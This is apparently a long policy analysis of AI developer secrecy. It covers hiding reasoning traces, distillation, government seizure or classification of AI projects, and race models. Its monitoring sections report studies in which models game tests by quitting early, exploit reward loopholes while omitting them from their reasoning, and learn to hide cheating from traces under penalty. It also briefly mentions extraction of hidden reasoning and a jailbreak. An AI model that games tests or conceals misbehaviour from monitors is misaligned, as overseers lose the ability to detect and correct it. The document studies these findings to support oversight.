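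The ministry is right that the technique is ordinary, and Anthropic itself calls distillation "widely used and legitimate". Its complaint is about fake accounts and broken terms of service. Outsiders cannot check this complaint, because Anthropic based its attributions on network addresses, account metadata and tips from industry partners, and published none of the underlying records. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, since the same post argues that distillation strengthens the case for controls on chip exports. Large-scale distillation probably took place, given how many accusers describe it, but its effect is much less certain. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI.

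Hiding the traces did not stop others from trying to get them. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which would have been pointless if DeepSeek could have read the original. Such a reconstruction is probably worse training material than the original, so hiding the traces did at least make copying harder. But *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Willison, 2026) describes a study published in August in which researchers recovered hidden reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. One of the researchers, Joachim Schaeffer, told The Stack that it would be a big deal if any lab could train on such data, but stressed that there was no proof that one had.

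### What outsiders lose

Suppose a housing office uses a model to assess applications, and the model finds that a family earns too much to qualify. The full trace might contain a line that treats the family's yearly income as monthly. The family's adviser could point to that line, and the office could correct the decision in minutes. A summary might mention only that the model compared the income with the limit. With neither, the adviser has to argue that the result is wrong without knowing where the error is. Programmers have the same problem when a product they built on a model whose trace is hidden fails, and some of those who complained about empty summaries wanted the summaries for debugging.

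Hiding reasoning traces deprives outside researchers of a way to study how models behave unobserved. In OpenAI's 2025 study *CoT Monitoring*, one model monitored another for cheating on programming tasks, such as quitting the tests early so that they appeared to pass. The monitor caught 60% of these cases when given only the actions and 95% when also given the trace. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) released most of OpenAI's test sets for measuring how much traces reveal, along with code. Outsiders can run these tests on open-weight models, but for the strongest closed models they have to rely on the developer's results.

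### A trace may not show what produced the answer

All of this assumes that the trace reflects how the model reached its answer, and often it does not. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested this by asking models each question twice, the second time with a hint about the answer in the prompt. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so a trace that reflected its reasoning would mention the hint. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a loophole that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to use the loophole in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the tasks their traces mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

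A misread figure in a trace is a useful lead, but a trace with no visible errors proves little. If the housing adviser suspects that the family's surname affected the result, running the same application with a different surname would be a much better test than reading the trace. That test requires access to the model and the exact input, but not the trace.

A hint on a multiple-choice question is also a hard test for the trace, because the model can use the hint without writing anything down. Traces should reveal more when the model cannot solve the task without them, but that safeguard is weakening. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* reported that better base models can solve more without written reasoning. It predicts that traces will become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. OpenAI's Astra model already fits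 that pattern. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's traces contain less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

### Do private traces stay more candid?

OpenAI's argument for hiding traces in order to monitor them depends on what makes a model less candid in its traces. The best evidence suggests that training does. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI's researchers penalised a model when its trace revealed cheating. The model still cheated, though somewhat less, and its traces no longer mentioned the cheating.

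Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a similar effect in a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the traces, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned in the traces rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, that share stayed about the same. Even after the penalty, nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts still appeared in the traces, so the traces were less reliable but still useful.

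These results are a good reason not to punish a model for what it writes in its trace, but they are not direct evidence against showing the trace, since readers who cannot change the model's training put no pressure on the model. The argument for secrecy has to be the indirect one that once the public can see embarrassing traces, the company will be tempted to train them to look better. DeepSeek's training of R1 gives this some support. DeepSeek rewarded the model for keeping its traces in one language, to make them more readable, and in a later stage it checked the traces as well as the answers for harmful content.

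But hiding traces from the public does not remove the pressure either. Google hides its models' raw reasoning, and the penalty reached it anyway. The company's own monitor still reads hidden traces, so a model able to tailor its trace to a reader would have a reason to do so in private too. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported in March 2026 that models were mostly bad at this. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is much better at it, and that nobody knew this at the model's release because the test did not yet exist.

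Training can also make traces more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its trace helps predict its output. The method improved monitoring in all three of the models whose traces the researchers had deliberately made less revealing. If this works on frontier models, developers will have less reason to assume that only traces left alone in training are candid. In the meantime, a company that hides traces to keep them candid could at least state publicly whether any part of training rewarded or penalised them, since this would give rivals almost nothing to copy.

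### Would access for researchers be enough?

Research usually requires much less text than distillation. The smallest campaign Anthropic alleged involved 150,000 exchanges, whereas a few thousand could be enough to study whether traces mention a planted hint. A developer could give researchers that many under a contract that forbids training on them, and a leak would do little harm. It could share more traces from old models such as o1-preview, which OpenAI has retired, because a rival would now learn very little from them. Limited access would therefore let researchers study models while addressing most of the concern about copying, provided that they can choose their own questions and publish what they find.

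It would not help the family in the housing example, who need the trace of one decision. Giving everyone their own traces on request would recreate the original problem, because anyone with 24,000 fake accounts could ask for 24,000 sets. A narrower rule could work, in which the developer releases the trace of a contested decision to the housing office, a customer whose identity it can verify, and the office passes the trace on to the family. A rival could not easily collect millions of traces that way. The family would still need someone to warn them that the trace may leave out what decided their case.

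## Governments that might take over a project or classify it

A government can nationalise an AI project by law or by force, or it can leave the project with its owners and classify it, which means forbidding them to tell others what they know. So a developer may want to hide things from the state, and the state may order it to hide things from everyone else.

### What a government needs to know before it steps in

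Bostrom argued in 2017 that some kinds of openness make nationalisation more likely and others less likely. If developers are open about what their systems can do and what they expect to build next, a government can see when and where to intervene. If they are open about their science and source code, the work spreads across more companies and countries, and a government that takes over one project gains little that others lack. Bostrom also thought open publication might foster a research culture hostile to outside control.

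It follows that a developer who fears theft and a developer who fears seizure should hide different things:

| Item | If the developer fears theft | If the developer fears seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Code and training methods | Hide, because they help others rebuild the system | Publish, so that there is less to seize |
| Weights | Hide | Publishing removes the prize, but gives it to everyone |
| Test results, unreleased models | Little need to hide | Hide, because they show when to act |
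| Plans and expected dates | Little need to hide | Hide, because officials could prepare |
| Location of the computers | Hide | Hide, or spread them over several countries |
| Intended values and rules | Publish | Publish |

Most developers publish capability tests and keep their training code private, as if they fear theft. A company that expected the government to take it over would do roughly the opposite. But test results also help sell a model, so this behavior is weak evidence of what companies expect.

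Bostrom's argument about code holds up less well today than his argument about capabilities. Leading models now depend on large data centres, and publishing the source code does not make the trained weights or the data centres harder to seize. Bostrom noted that governments can control computing power to some extent, and that computing power matters more once everyone has the same algorithms.

Hiding capabilities from a government is also hard when outsiders use the product. In June 2026 Anthropic shut off access to its newly released models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the Trump administration put export controls on them. Masnick recounts on the blog Techdirt that a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, triggered the intervention, and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, alerted the government. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traces the intervention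 to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Anthropic has since released newer Fable models to the public. The case supports Bostrom's point that knowledge of capabilities invites intervention, since officials acted without needing any of Anthropic's code, although Anthropic did not make the decision to tell them.

### The atomic bomb

The best-known state-run technical project is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and most members of Congress didn't know what the money they approved was for. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) cites the project in a footnote as a warning about democratic control, because only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed and they learned very little about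 it.

Historians broadly agree that few members of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project. Officials briefed three leaders of the House in February 1944 and four senators that June. Bostrom's claim that Vice President Harry Truman was unaware of the project until President Roosevelt died is slightly too strong. In 1943 Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, agreed to drop his questions about a plant in Washington State. He wrote to a friend that summer that the plant had to do with a secret weapon and a terrific explosion. But he did not get a full briefing until April 25, 1945, nearly two weeks into his presidency.

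Soviet intelligence had reports on British bomb research by late 1941. Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and other spies later passed on information from inside Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was nearly a copy of the American plutonium bomb. The secrecy also drew attention to the American project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

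The Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress better than from the Soviet Union. Its secrecy did hold against Germany and Japan, America's wartime enemies, so it would be unfair to judge it only by its failure against an ally. The stolen designs also helped the Soviet Union less than one might expect, because it still had to find uranium and build an industry to process it. The historian David Holloway estimated that it could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any spying. Stolen AI training methods would likewise leave a thief with much of the work still to do, but stolen weights would not.

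After the war Congress put nuclear research under a civilian commission, but extended the secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called restricted data, which covered all information about making atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using it to generate power. Information usually becomes classified when an official decides that it is sensitive, but restricted data are secret from the moment they exist, unless the government decides to release them. On the usual reading, a physicist who worked out a bomb design alone, without seeing any government files, could break the law by showing it to a colleague.

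The act also ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Senator Brien McMahon, who sponsored it, reportedly said later that he would not have ended the cooperation if he had known about the two countries' secret wartime agreement. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

In 1979 the US government tested its power over privately assembled knowledge by obtaining a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, had pieced the design together from interviews and public sources. Six months later a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court ruled on whether the Constitution allows such a ban.

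A similar law for AI would be much harder to enforce. The government could control nuclear weapons partly through their rare materials, and most of the important nuclear scientists already worked for it. AI researchers work at private companies and universities in many countries, and they publish often. A law on restricted data could probably stop a few American companies from disclosing their newest methods, but it might also stop them from warning the public about a danger in a model that millions of people use.

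### Cryptography in the 1970s

Until the 1970s governments did most serious work on codes. In the US this was the job of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers set up a secret code over a line that anyone can tap. Three researchers at MIT devised a practical version, RSA, in 1977.

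That summer an NSA employee wrote to the organisers of a cryptography conference to warn that publishing such work might break the rules on exporting weapons. The agency said the employee had acted alone. Stanford's lawyers were willing to defend Hellman but less sure that they could defend his students, so Hellman presented their papers himself. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two inventors who had applied for patents on encryption devices, one of them the computer scientist George Davida. After protests, it withdrew both orders within months.

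The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought an agreement. In 1981 a panel of academics and officials recommended that authors send their papers to the agency before publication. The agency could ask for changes, which the authors could refuse. Davida, a panel member, dissented and saw no need for any restraint.

The arrangement did little to slow the field. In 1989, when Xerox withheld a paper by the cryptographer Ralph Merkle at the NSA's request, the activist John Gilmore posted a copy online. Public-key cryptography became the basis of secure payment on the internet. The NSA's worry was reasonable, since strong public codes do make spying harder, but the agency underestimated the benefits of letting everyone use them. It also could not have kept the idea secret for long. Researchers at Stanford and MIT discovered public-key cryptography independently within a few years of British government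 codebreakers, who had found it in the early 1970s and kept it secret until 1997.

### The request of 2026

In 2026 the NSA faced a similar problem with AI companies. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the agency they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics that could help unlock encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The conversations began in the summer and stayed secret for months.

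In early December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency reportedly also wanted to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate with it (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. The NSA disputes the reports and denies that it is slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs*).

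The two companies gave their own account on December 5, in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They did not announce a pause, but they urged everyone to move to newer encryption standards, which the weaknesses do not affect, and promised to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

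This is a fairly good compromise for the public. A bank can replace its encryption without knowing how to break the old kind, so it loses little if the companies withhold the method. But withholding it may not delay others for long. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third could too, in China or elsewhere.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made a related argument the day before the statement. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports telling the government first about discoveries that threaten systems in use, since defenders need time to respond. But she distinguishes being cautious about disclosing a discovery from slowing the research that leads to it. People trust a code because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within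 one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the history of the 1970s supports her on this point.

A pause would make more sense if the main danger were theft from the companies, because thieves cannot steal results that nobody has produced. But it would also leave everyone less able to tell how urgently to replace the old codes. Which matters more depends on how close other countries are to the same results, which the NSA may know something about but outsiders do not.

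The agency's influence apparently goes beyond cryptography. VandeHei writes that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He calls this in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". He broadly approves of the cooperation, but if the account is right, a government agency is deciding which AI models people may use, by standards that outsiders cannot read or challenge. In 1981, researchers at least knew the terms of the NSA's review and could refuse to take part.

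### The Pentagon and Claude

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025. The two sides then fell out over how the department could use Claude, Anthropic's model. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the US.

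Months of talks failed, and in March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products endanger national security. Hegseth acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the decisions in two courts. President Trump also ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

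Courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation and blocked both wider bans. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety and, as Gellis and Masnick report, that it had denied the company due process. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained" models might shut down during a military operation.

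On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

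Secrecy would have done little for Anthropic here, because the department was already a customer and knew what Claude could do. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* that emails released by a court show the fight was over guardrails, not access. If Anthropic had hidden Claude's abilities from the start, it might never have won the contract. It would then have avoided the dispute but had no say over how the military used AI.

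If Anthropic had published Claude's weights, the department could have run the model on its own computers and trained away any refusals it disliked. It would then have had no reason to punish the company, but Anthropic could have done very little to enforce its limits. Anthropic's leverage came from keeping the model closed. That control also gave the department a reason for concern, because a supplier that can restrict a model could do so at a bad moment.

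Stating its views on AI safety in public probably helped Anthropic, because it made retaliation easier to argue, and the company won on that point in one court. The publicity may also have made the government less willing to compromise, since Trump and Hegseth attacked the company in public once the talks broke down.

Whether the Pentagon was trying to co-opt Claude depends on who should decide how an army uses its tools. Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. A defender of the Pentagon could reply that the government, unlike Anthropic, was elected. Either way, the state penalised the company for refusing rather than seizing the model. This is easier than running an AI project and may be nearly as effective against a company that depends on government business.

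### Should the state run the project?

Some people want the state to take over openly. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted and largely welcomed a government-led project to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. That November a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme, like the Manhattan Project, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Other proposals are international. A "CERN for AI" would copy the European physics laboratory that many governments fund, and an "Intelsat for AI" would copy the satellite consortium that the US led and co-owned with other countries.

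Supporters argue that a state can protect a system better than a company can because it can vet staff and hunt foreign spies, whereas AI companies still largely handle their own security. A single project would also have fewer close competitors at home, so it could pause for safety work without losing its lead. Voters can also remove a government, while most people affected by an AI company have no vote on who runs it.

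All three advantages have limits. Spies worked on the Manhattan Project despite its army guards, and putting everything in one place gives a thief a single target. A national project could also prompt other countries to start their own. Voters can only judge what they know about, and if the government classifies the project, most legislators and journalists will know little about it. Judges will often defer to officials who cite national security. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued that secrecy also lets institutions decay from within.

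The most serious objection to a state project is that it could put the most powerful system in the hands of the executive, which already commands the army and the police. Bostrom's 2025 paper warns that AGI could automate intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military work, and so make coups easier. Leaders who want to seize power usually need many people to cooperate, and some refuse. If machines did the work, those leaders would need far fewer people.

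### A company that is hard to seize

Bostrom prefers to leave AGI to one or more companies whose shares people and governments worldwide can buy, an arrangement he calls open global investment. Each company would operate under the laws of its home country, which could still forbid a dangerous product or halt development until the company met safety standards. But the home government would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreign owners to sell.

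Several measures would make that promise harder to break. Foreign governments could each own a substantial stake, perhaps up to 20%, so that seizing the company would harm many powerful owners. Treaties could protect its property. The company could also spread its data centres over several countries, so that if the home government broke its word, the other governments could seize the centres on their soil. Bostrom also imagines a technical lock that would let an agreed number of parties, acting together, disable critical hardware remotely.

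Bostrom argues that a company with shareholders around the world would be fairer than an American state project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If a fraction p of people share something equally and everyone else gets nothing, the coefficient is 1 − p. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so a project that benefited all of them equally and nobody else would score about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that share ownership worldwide is slightly less unequal, at 0.90 to 0.92. Taxes on the company's profits would spread the benefits further.

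That is a small advantage, and it concerns money more than control. In Bostrom's illustration, one class of shares carries one vote each and another, some of which might go to founders, carries 1,000 votes each. If founders held 1% of the company's shares, all with 1,000 votes, and everyone else held shares with one vote, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. An American with no savings would have a vote in the election that chose the head of a state project, but no say in the company except through the government. People in poor countries would have very little influence under either arrangement, as Bostrom acknowledges, though charities or their governments could buy shares for them.

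Measures against government seizure also conflict with protection against theft. Spreading data centres across many countries makes them harder for one government to seize but gives spies more places to break in, and Bostrom recommends it only as far as security allows. Public shareholders expect to hear about a company's abilities and plans, and Bostrom warned in 2017 that this information could help a government decide when to intervene.

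Bostrom's model is also aimed mainly at expropriation, and the American government did not expropriate anyone in 2026. It used export controls, a blacklist and, by VandeHei's account, private vetting of AI models. Foreign shareholders might make officials hesitate before using such tools, but Bostrom's model deliberately leaves governments the power to regulate. A government can use that power in secret or to punish a company it dislikes. Limiting such uses would require published rules and courts willing to enforce them.

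## Whether knowing rivals' progress makes a race more dangerous

A developer might have reason to hide how capable its systems are even if nobody could steal, seize or copy them, because the information itself could make a race more dangerous. Rivals who learn that they are close behind may cut safety work to get ahead, and the leader may then cut its own to stay in front. This argument rests largely on one short mathematical model, and later models with more realistic assumptions only partly support it.

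### The 2013 model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds its AI first. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

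A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which equals the gap between the lowest and highest possible capability when μ = 1 and half that gap when μ = 2.

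The model is then solved for a Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the cut raises the team's expected payoff by εse/μ. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers the expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects are equal when s = μ/(en).

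If each team knows only its own capability x, strong teams can be more cautious because they will probably win anyway. The same balancing gives s = x/(en − e + 1).

If every team's capability is public, only the capability gap Δ between the top two teams matters. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. At maximum enmity (e = 1), it gets nothing from losing, so it will overtake if it can do so with any safety left. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to Δ, where overtaking would mean certain disaster. With less enmity, the second team is less willing to sacrifice safety to win, so the leader can stay at Δ/e.

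Averaging over all the capabilities that chance might hand out gives the overall risk:

| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en), or 0 if μ ≥ en |
| Their own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)], or (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ] if μ ≥ en − e + 1 |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)], plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ] if μ ≥ e |

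### What the formulas give

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Without information, two bitter rivals with μ = 1 both choose a safety level of 0.5. With private information, each sets its safety at half its capability. The stronger team's capability averages 2/3, so the winner's safety averages 1/3 and the risk is 67%. With public information, the winner's safety equals its lead, which also averages 1/3, so the risk is again 67%.

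At μ = 2, capability matters more and all teams take fewer risks. Teams without information take none, because cutting corners would improve their chances too little. With private information, the winner's average capability is 4/3 and its average safety is 2/3, so the risk is 33%. With public information, the average lead is now also 2/3, but the risk is 42%. It is higher because a team with a lead of 1.5 can't be more than completely safe, so the excess lead doesn't offset the risk in close races.

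The third row shows that public information can also be safer than private information. Here enmity is only 0.5, and capability matters little. With private information, the winner is usually a weak team that doesn't know its rival is even weaker, so it takes large risks to beat an opponent it would have beaten anyway. Its safety averages 22%. With public information, the leader can see its lead and knows that the second team would rather lose than run a very high risk of disaster. The leader can therefore set its safety at twice its lead, and its safety averages 33%.

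Having no information is never worse than the other two cases, a pattern Armstrong and colleagues call "the curse of too much information". They thought AI research in 2013 was close to the no-information case, since people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. It is hard to see how anyone could restore that ignorance now that developers test their models constantly.

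The last two rows weaken the case for secrecy further. When μ = 2, two bitter rivals who hide their capabilities from each other reduce the risk from 42% to 33%. If they leave everything public but halve their enmity, the risk falls to 23%. Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust, so hiding capabilities may make the larger reduction harder to achieve. With five bitter rivals, hiding capabilities makes almost no difference to the risk.

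### When luck also matters

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, made the outcome partly a matter of luck. They kept the same ingredients, with two states as the racers, but replaced the certain win with a logistic function. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, then

probability that state 1 wins = 1 / (1 + exp[−m(k₁ − k₂)])

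The number m is the race's decisiveness. At m = 0 each team is equally likely to win, and as m grows towards infinity the result approaches that of the 2013 model.

Suppose two equally capable states are both completely safe, and enmity is 0.9. Each expects a payoff of 0.55, the average of 1 for winning and 0.1 for losing. One of them considers cutting its safety to 0.9. At m = 2, this raises its chance of winning from 50% to only 55%, and its expected payoff falls slightly, to 0.54. At m = 6, its chance of winning rises to 65% and its expected payoff to 0.62, so it reduces its safety, and its rival has the same reason to do so in response.

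Revealing capabilities has two opposing effects in this model. States that turn out to be far apart compete less, because both expect the stronger one to win. States that turn out to be close may cut safety drastically to get ahead. When m is low, the second effect is weak, since even close rivals gain little from a small edge. Public information is then safer than private information, because it removes the risks that weak states take when they cannot tell how they compare. For μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, private information becomes safer above about m = 6.

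That is a fairly decisive race. At m = 6, the stronger state would win about 95% of the time if it had an average lead and both states were equally careful. High decisiveness isn't sufficient either, as the row with enmity of 0.5 and μ of 0.5 shows.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser can cause a disaster, for example by testing its own version of the technology. This possibility raised the risk in all three information cases, because each state then benefits less from its own caution. Several AI companies are now building similar systems at once, so their situation seems closer to this kind of race than to one in which only the winner's safety matters.

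### Four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with four cases:

| | Rivals close together | Rivals far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities private | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | American and Soviet long-range missiles: high risk |
| Capabilities public | The space race after Sputnik: high risk | States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

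The missile race is the most instructive example. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The US rushed to catch up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented some of the buildup, and an AI company that exaggerates its progress could have the same effect on its rivals. But the model would also predict that the leader relaxes when the gap is large and known, and the US instead kept building. By 1965, four years after learning it was ahead, it had more than 1,000 missiles.

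The cases were chosen to illustrate the theory, so they do little to test it. South Africa is also an odd example of a country close to its rivals, since the powers it was hiding from included the US and the Soviet Union. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which used human players, gives some reason to doubt that laggards give up. Competitive pressure led participants to make unsafe choices even when they personally stood to lose from them, though they made fewer when the personal risk was high.

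### Slowing down together

The racers in both models cannot agree to slow down, although the leading companies say they would like to. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered, "I think so." That September, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

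Once companies can hold back, they can also respond to what they learn about a rival's progress. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms would each stop if the other did, but each learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. If the delay is long enough, both may keep racing until disaster strikes. But faster detection doesn't always help, because when firms trust each other only moderately, it can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

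The same economists' *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that firms can hide new models until release, which is closer to current practice. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, and firms can advance at any speed up to 1 but stay safe by matching g. A firm that secretly races for a period L before its rival can see the result gains a lead of L(1 − g). If g is 0.5 and models stay hidden for six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed work.

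If the risk of disaster is low, firms race however much they can see of each other's progress. If the risk is high enough, they can sustain restraint however long it takes them to see it. In between, restraint survives only if that delay is short, so both firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before release, provided that someone can check that they do. These models also simplify by assuming only two firms and a level of risk that both know. Still, they show that the 2013 result depends on treating the race as a single choice that nobody can revisit.

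### Spies, the public and published methods

The 2013 and 2023 models also take what the racers know as given. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real states spy on each other and sometimes disclose their capabilities voluntarily. Companies also hire each other's staff. If a rival already knows how far a developer has got, hiding the same facts from everyone else does not make the race less dangerous.

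The models include only the competing teams, not the voters, customers, courts or regulators who might learn about a dangerous race and demand more caution. If public pressure produced a rule that kept every team's safety at 0.9 or above, the risk would be at most 10% in every row of the 2013 results, whatever the teams knew. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy and so make public debate about the risks harder. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo once saw racing as a reason for secrecy but no longer does.

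The models also cover only the disclosure of a team's capability, not of its methods. Suppose that in the 2013 model, with public information and e = 1, the leader has a capability of 0.8 and its rival 0.4. The leader's safety is 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%. If the leader publishes its methods and the rival's capability rises to 0.6, the gap halves and the risk rises to 80%. Publishing a test score would change neither team's capability, so the risk would stay at 60%.

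In practice a score can also speed up a rival by showing that something is possible. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, cites OpenAI's report that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Ding models a laboratory that finds a dangerous capability and can warn the people who could defend against it. A rival that hears a public warning learns that the danger is real, which is a reason to slow down, but also that the laboratory is probably well advanced, which is a reason to hurry. In the model, the most advanced laboratories stay silent more often because they lose most when rivals speed up.

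In one numerical example, the rival speeds up after 61% of public warnings. When laboratories can also warn defenders confidentially, the figure falls to 8%, and they report more of the dangers they find. The inputs are invented, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for real companies. Ding also finds that when laboratories gain nothing from speaking up except a lower risk of an accident that would hurt them too, voluntary public warnings make accidents less likely overall, even though some rivals speed up. The risk of speeding up a rival is a reason to be careful about who hears certain warnings first, but it does little to justify giving no warning.

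### Which case today's developers are in

Developers publish test scores when they release a model, so the capabilities of released models are public. Their strongest internal models are often private for a time, as Mythos Preview was for its first six weeks. No company knows how hard the remaining steps towards much more powerful AI will be, which resembles the case without information. Of all these race models, the one in which developers hide new AI systems and release them after a delay fits these conditions best.

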